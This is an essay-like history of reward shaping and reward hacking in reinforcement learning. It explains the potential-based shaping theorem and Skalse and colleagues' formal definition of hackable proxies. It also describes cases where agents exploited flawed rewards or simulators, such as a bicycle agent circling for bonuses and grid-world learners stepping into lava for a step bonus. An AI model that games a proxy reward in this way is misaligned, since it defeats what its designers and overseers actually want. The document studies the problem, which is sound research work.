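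Randløv and Alstrøm had seen an instance and explained it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to any task without changing the best policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions that earns the most in the long run. Their answer was a reward of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from situation s to situation s′. This is the rule that Krakovna and colleagues later described, with a discount γ added, a number such as 0.99 that makes later rewards count for less. Φ is again the value that the designer gives each situation, known as its potential.

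The proof is short if one adds up the extra rewards along a route from s₀ to s_T, discounting each step once more than the last:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each move adds a term that the next move subtracts, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the route finishes at a goal where Φ is 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whichever route the rider took. The extra reward is therefore the same for every route, so it can't make a worse route beat a better one.

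The formula can reward a rider for standing still, but the discounted total is no greater than for going to the goal. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and suppose the rider stops 100 metres away. With γ = 0.99, each step of standing still earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point. One point per step for ever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The formula gives the same total to a rider who continues to the goal, and that rider also gets the original reward for arriving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loops, where single steps may earn a bonus but looping cannot raise the discounted total.

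Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without knowing more about the task, a designer cannot be sure that any other change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, will leave the best policy the same. They traced several well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to extra rewards that did not have this form, whereas Sims had removed his bugs one at a time.

Reinforcement learning researchers could prove that adding an extra reward did no harm partly because they treated it only as a hint, separate from the original reward, which stood for what the designer wanted. Most of the evolution researchers used a single score as both the goal and the guidance.

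### What the theorem does not cover

The separation also limits the result, because the formula preserves any mistake in the original reward. A potential-based bonus would not have stopped Sims's creatures from falling over, because ground speed was the goal he had written down. The theorem does not cover errors in the simulator or candidates that delete the answers.

It also describes the best policy, which a real learner may never find. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this in 160 training runs on small grid worlds, where the learner could see only the squares near it. Their results in a world with a strip of deadly lava show what the formula does and does not achieve:

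- None of the 20 runs with a simple bonus for progress, like the one that misled the cyclist, learned the task.
- A potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal did no better than having no extra reward.
- A potential based on the shortest walkable route speeded up learning.

The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in early training. The guarantee requires a potential of 0 wherever an attempt ends, including in the lava, and every other square has a negative potential. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The bonuses even out over a whole attempt, but a new agent that responds to single steps can die many times before it learns this. In a second world, without lava, some runs with the shortest-route potential got stuck in loops and never learned.

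Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) showed that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potential as its first estimate of how good each situation is. The effect of the bonuses is therefore modest, because they can give the learner a head start but no information about what its designer wanted.

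Many designers don't use the formula. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler rewards that lack the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its own rewards, which a language model wrote, also lack it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Researchers thus kept producing examples of the failure even after the field had made it a research problem and proved a theorem about it.

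### When the general problem got its own methods

Reinforcement learning researchers took much longer to study wrong goals than wrong hints. In 1998, they treated the circling bicycle as a setback on the way to a result. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* devoted a whole post to misspecified rewards, which it presented as a "failure mode" of reinforcement learning.

Six years later, Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compared a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect version that a designer uses, and called the pair hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

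In their example, a householder values three clean rooms equally, at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic gives a higher score to a robot that cleans the attic than to one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the householder would prefer the second robot. This reversal makes the proxy and the householder's values a hackable pair. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom cannot produce such a reversal, even though it ignores the kitchen.

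Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy can be hacked. If a system can choose its actions with any mixture of probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. The theorem doesn't show that a search will tend to hack the proxy, which is also part of the general problem, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for this reason.

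Their opening examples include Bird and Layzell's radio, a boat in a video game and universities that reject good applicants to look more selective. They knew of no peer-reviewed work specifically on reward hacking before 2022, though they mention a 2017 paper on the closely related problem of corrupted rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy.

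*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) then applied the idea to simulators. It calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to their real-world ranking. As an example of the danger, it cites the 1995 experiments in which Jakobi and his colleagues compared noise levels on their Khepera robot. It proves that any such case can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not always the reverse. This gives some formal support to Krakovna's decision to count simulator bugs as errors of specification.

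### Whether somebody else would have formulated it

Sociologists have long argued about how replaceable a scientific contribution is. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science, and that if one person had not made a discovery, someone else usually would have. He still thought great scientists were hard to replace, because it would take many others to make all the discoveries one of them made.

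Once somebody publishes a result, other people have little reason to discover it again, so a list of repeated discoveries can't show how many of the discoveries made only once would have taken decades longer if the first person had missed them.

The shaping theorem was itself discovered more than once. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus published a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method", and Ng and his colleagues re-established it 24 years later and added the partial converse. The result evidently didn't depend on any one discoverer. But it had been in print for more than two decades when Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle began to circle, and it still had not reached the people who needed it.

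Researchers explicitly stated the general problem with imperfect measures without relying on the field of AI safety. Wiener, Goodhart and Campbell had each stated a version of it by the end of the 1970s, and Taylor and Massey reached theirs by studying evolved swimming creatures.

Program repair is the closest thing to a test of whether noticing the failure would have led to a research problem without AI safety. By 2015, its researchers had developed definitions, measurements and remedies, drawing on software testing and statistics. But they studied patches, while robot builders studied simulators and reinforcement learning researchers studied extra rewards. The evidence suggests that each field would have worked out its own part of the problem without AI safety, but it gives less reason to think that anyone would have connected the parts.

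The 2018 collection might have stated the general problem, and it would probably have existed without AI safety, since Elizabeth Ostrowski's suggestion came before *Superintelligence* or *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Without that field's influence, though, its lesson might have been different. According to its abstract, evolutionary surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems", which is a general claim about creativity, not about fitness measures.

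Any date for when a general formulation would have appeared without safety researchers is conjecture. Expensive repairs had prompted general methods before, and gamed measures became expensive once companies trained language models on human ratings and released them to millions of people. Somebody would therefore probably have formulated the general problem by the early or middle 2020s, five to ten years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, perhaps under the name of overfitting or Goodhart's law. This estimate is shaky because safety researchers helped to develop training on human ratings, so without them gamed measures might also have become expensive later.

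People outside AI safety may have been less likely to come up with the idea that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable, and needs a solution before anyone builds such systems. It mattered most to people worried about machines that did not yet exist, and researchers who could change the score and try again had little reason to think of it. Wiener still published a version in 1960, decades before a research field formed around it.
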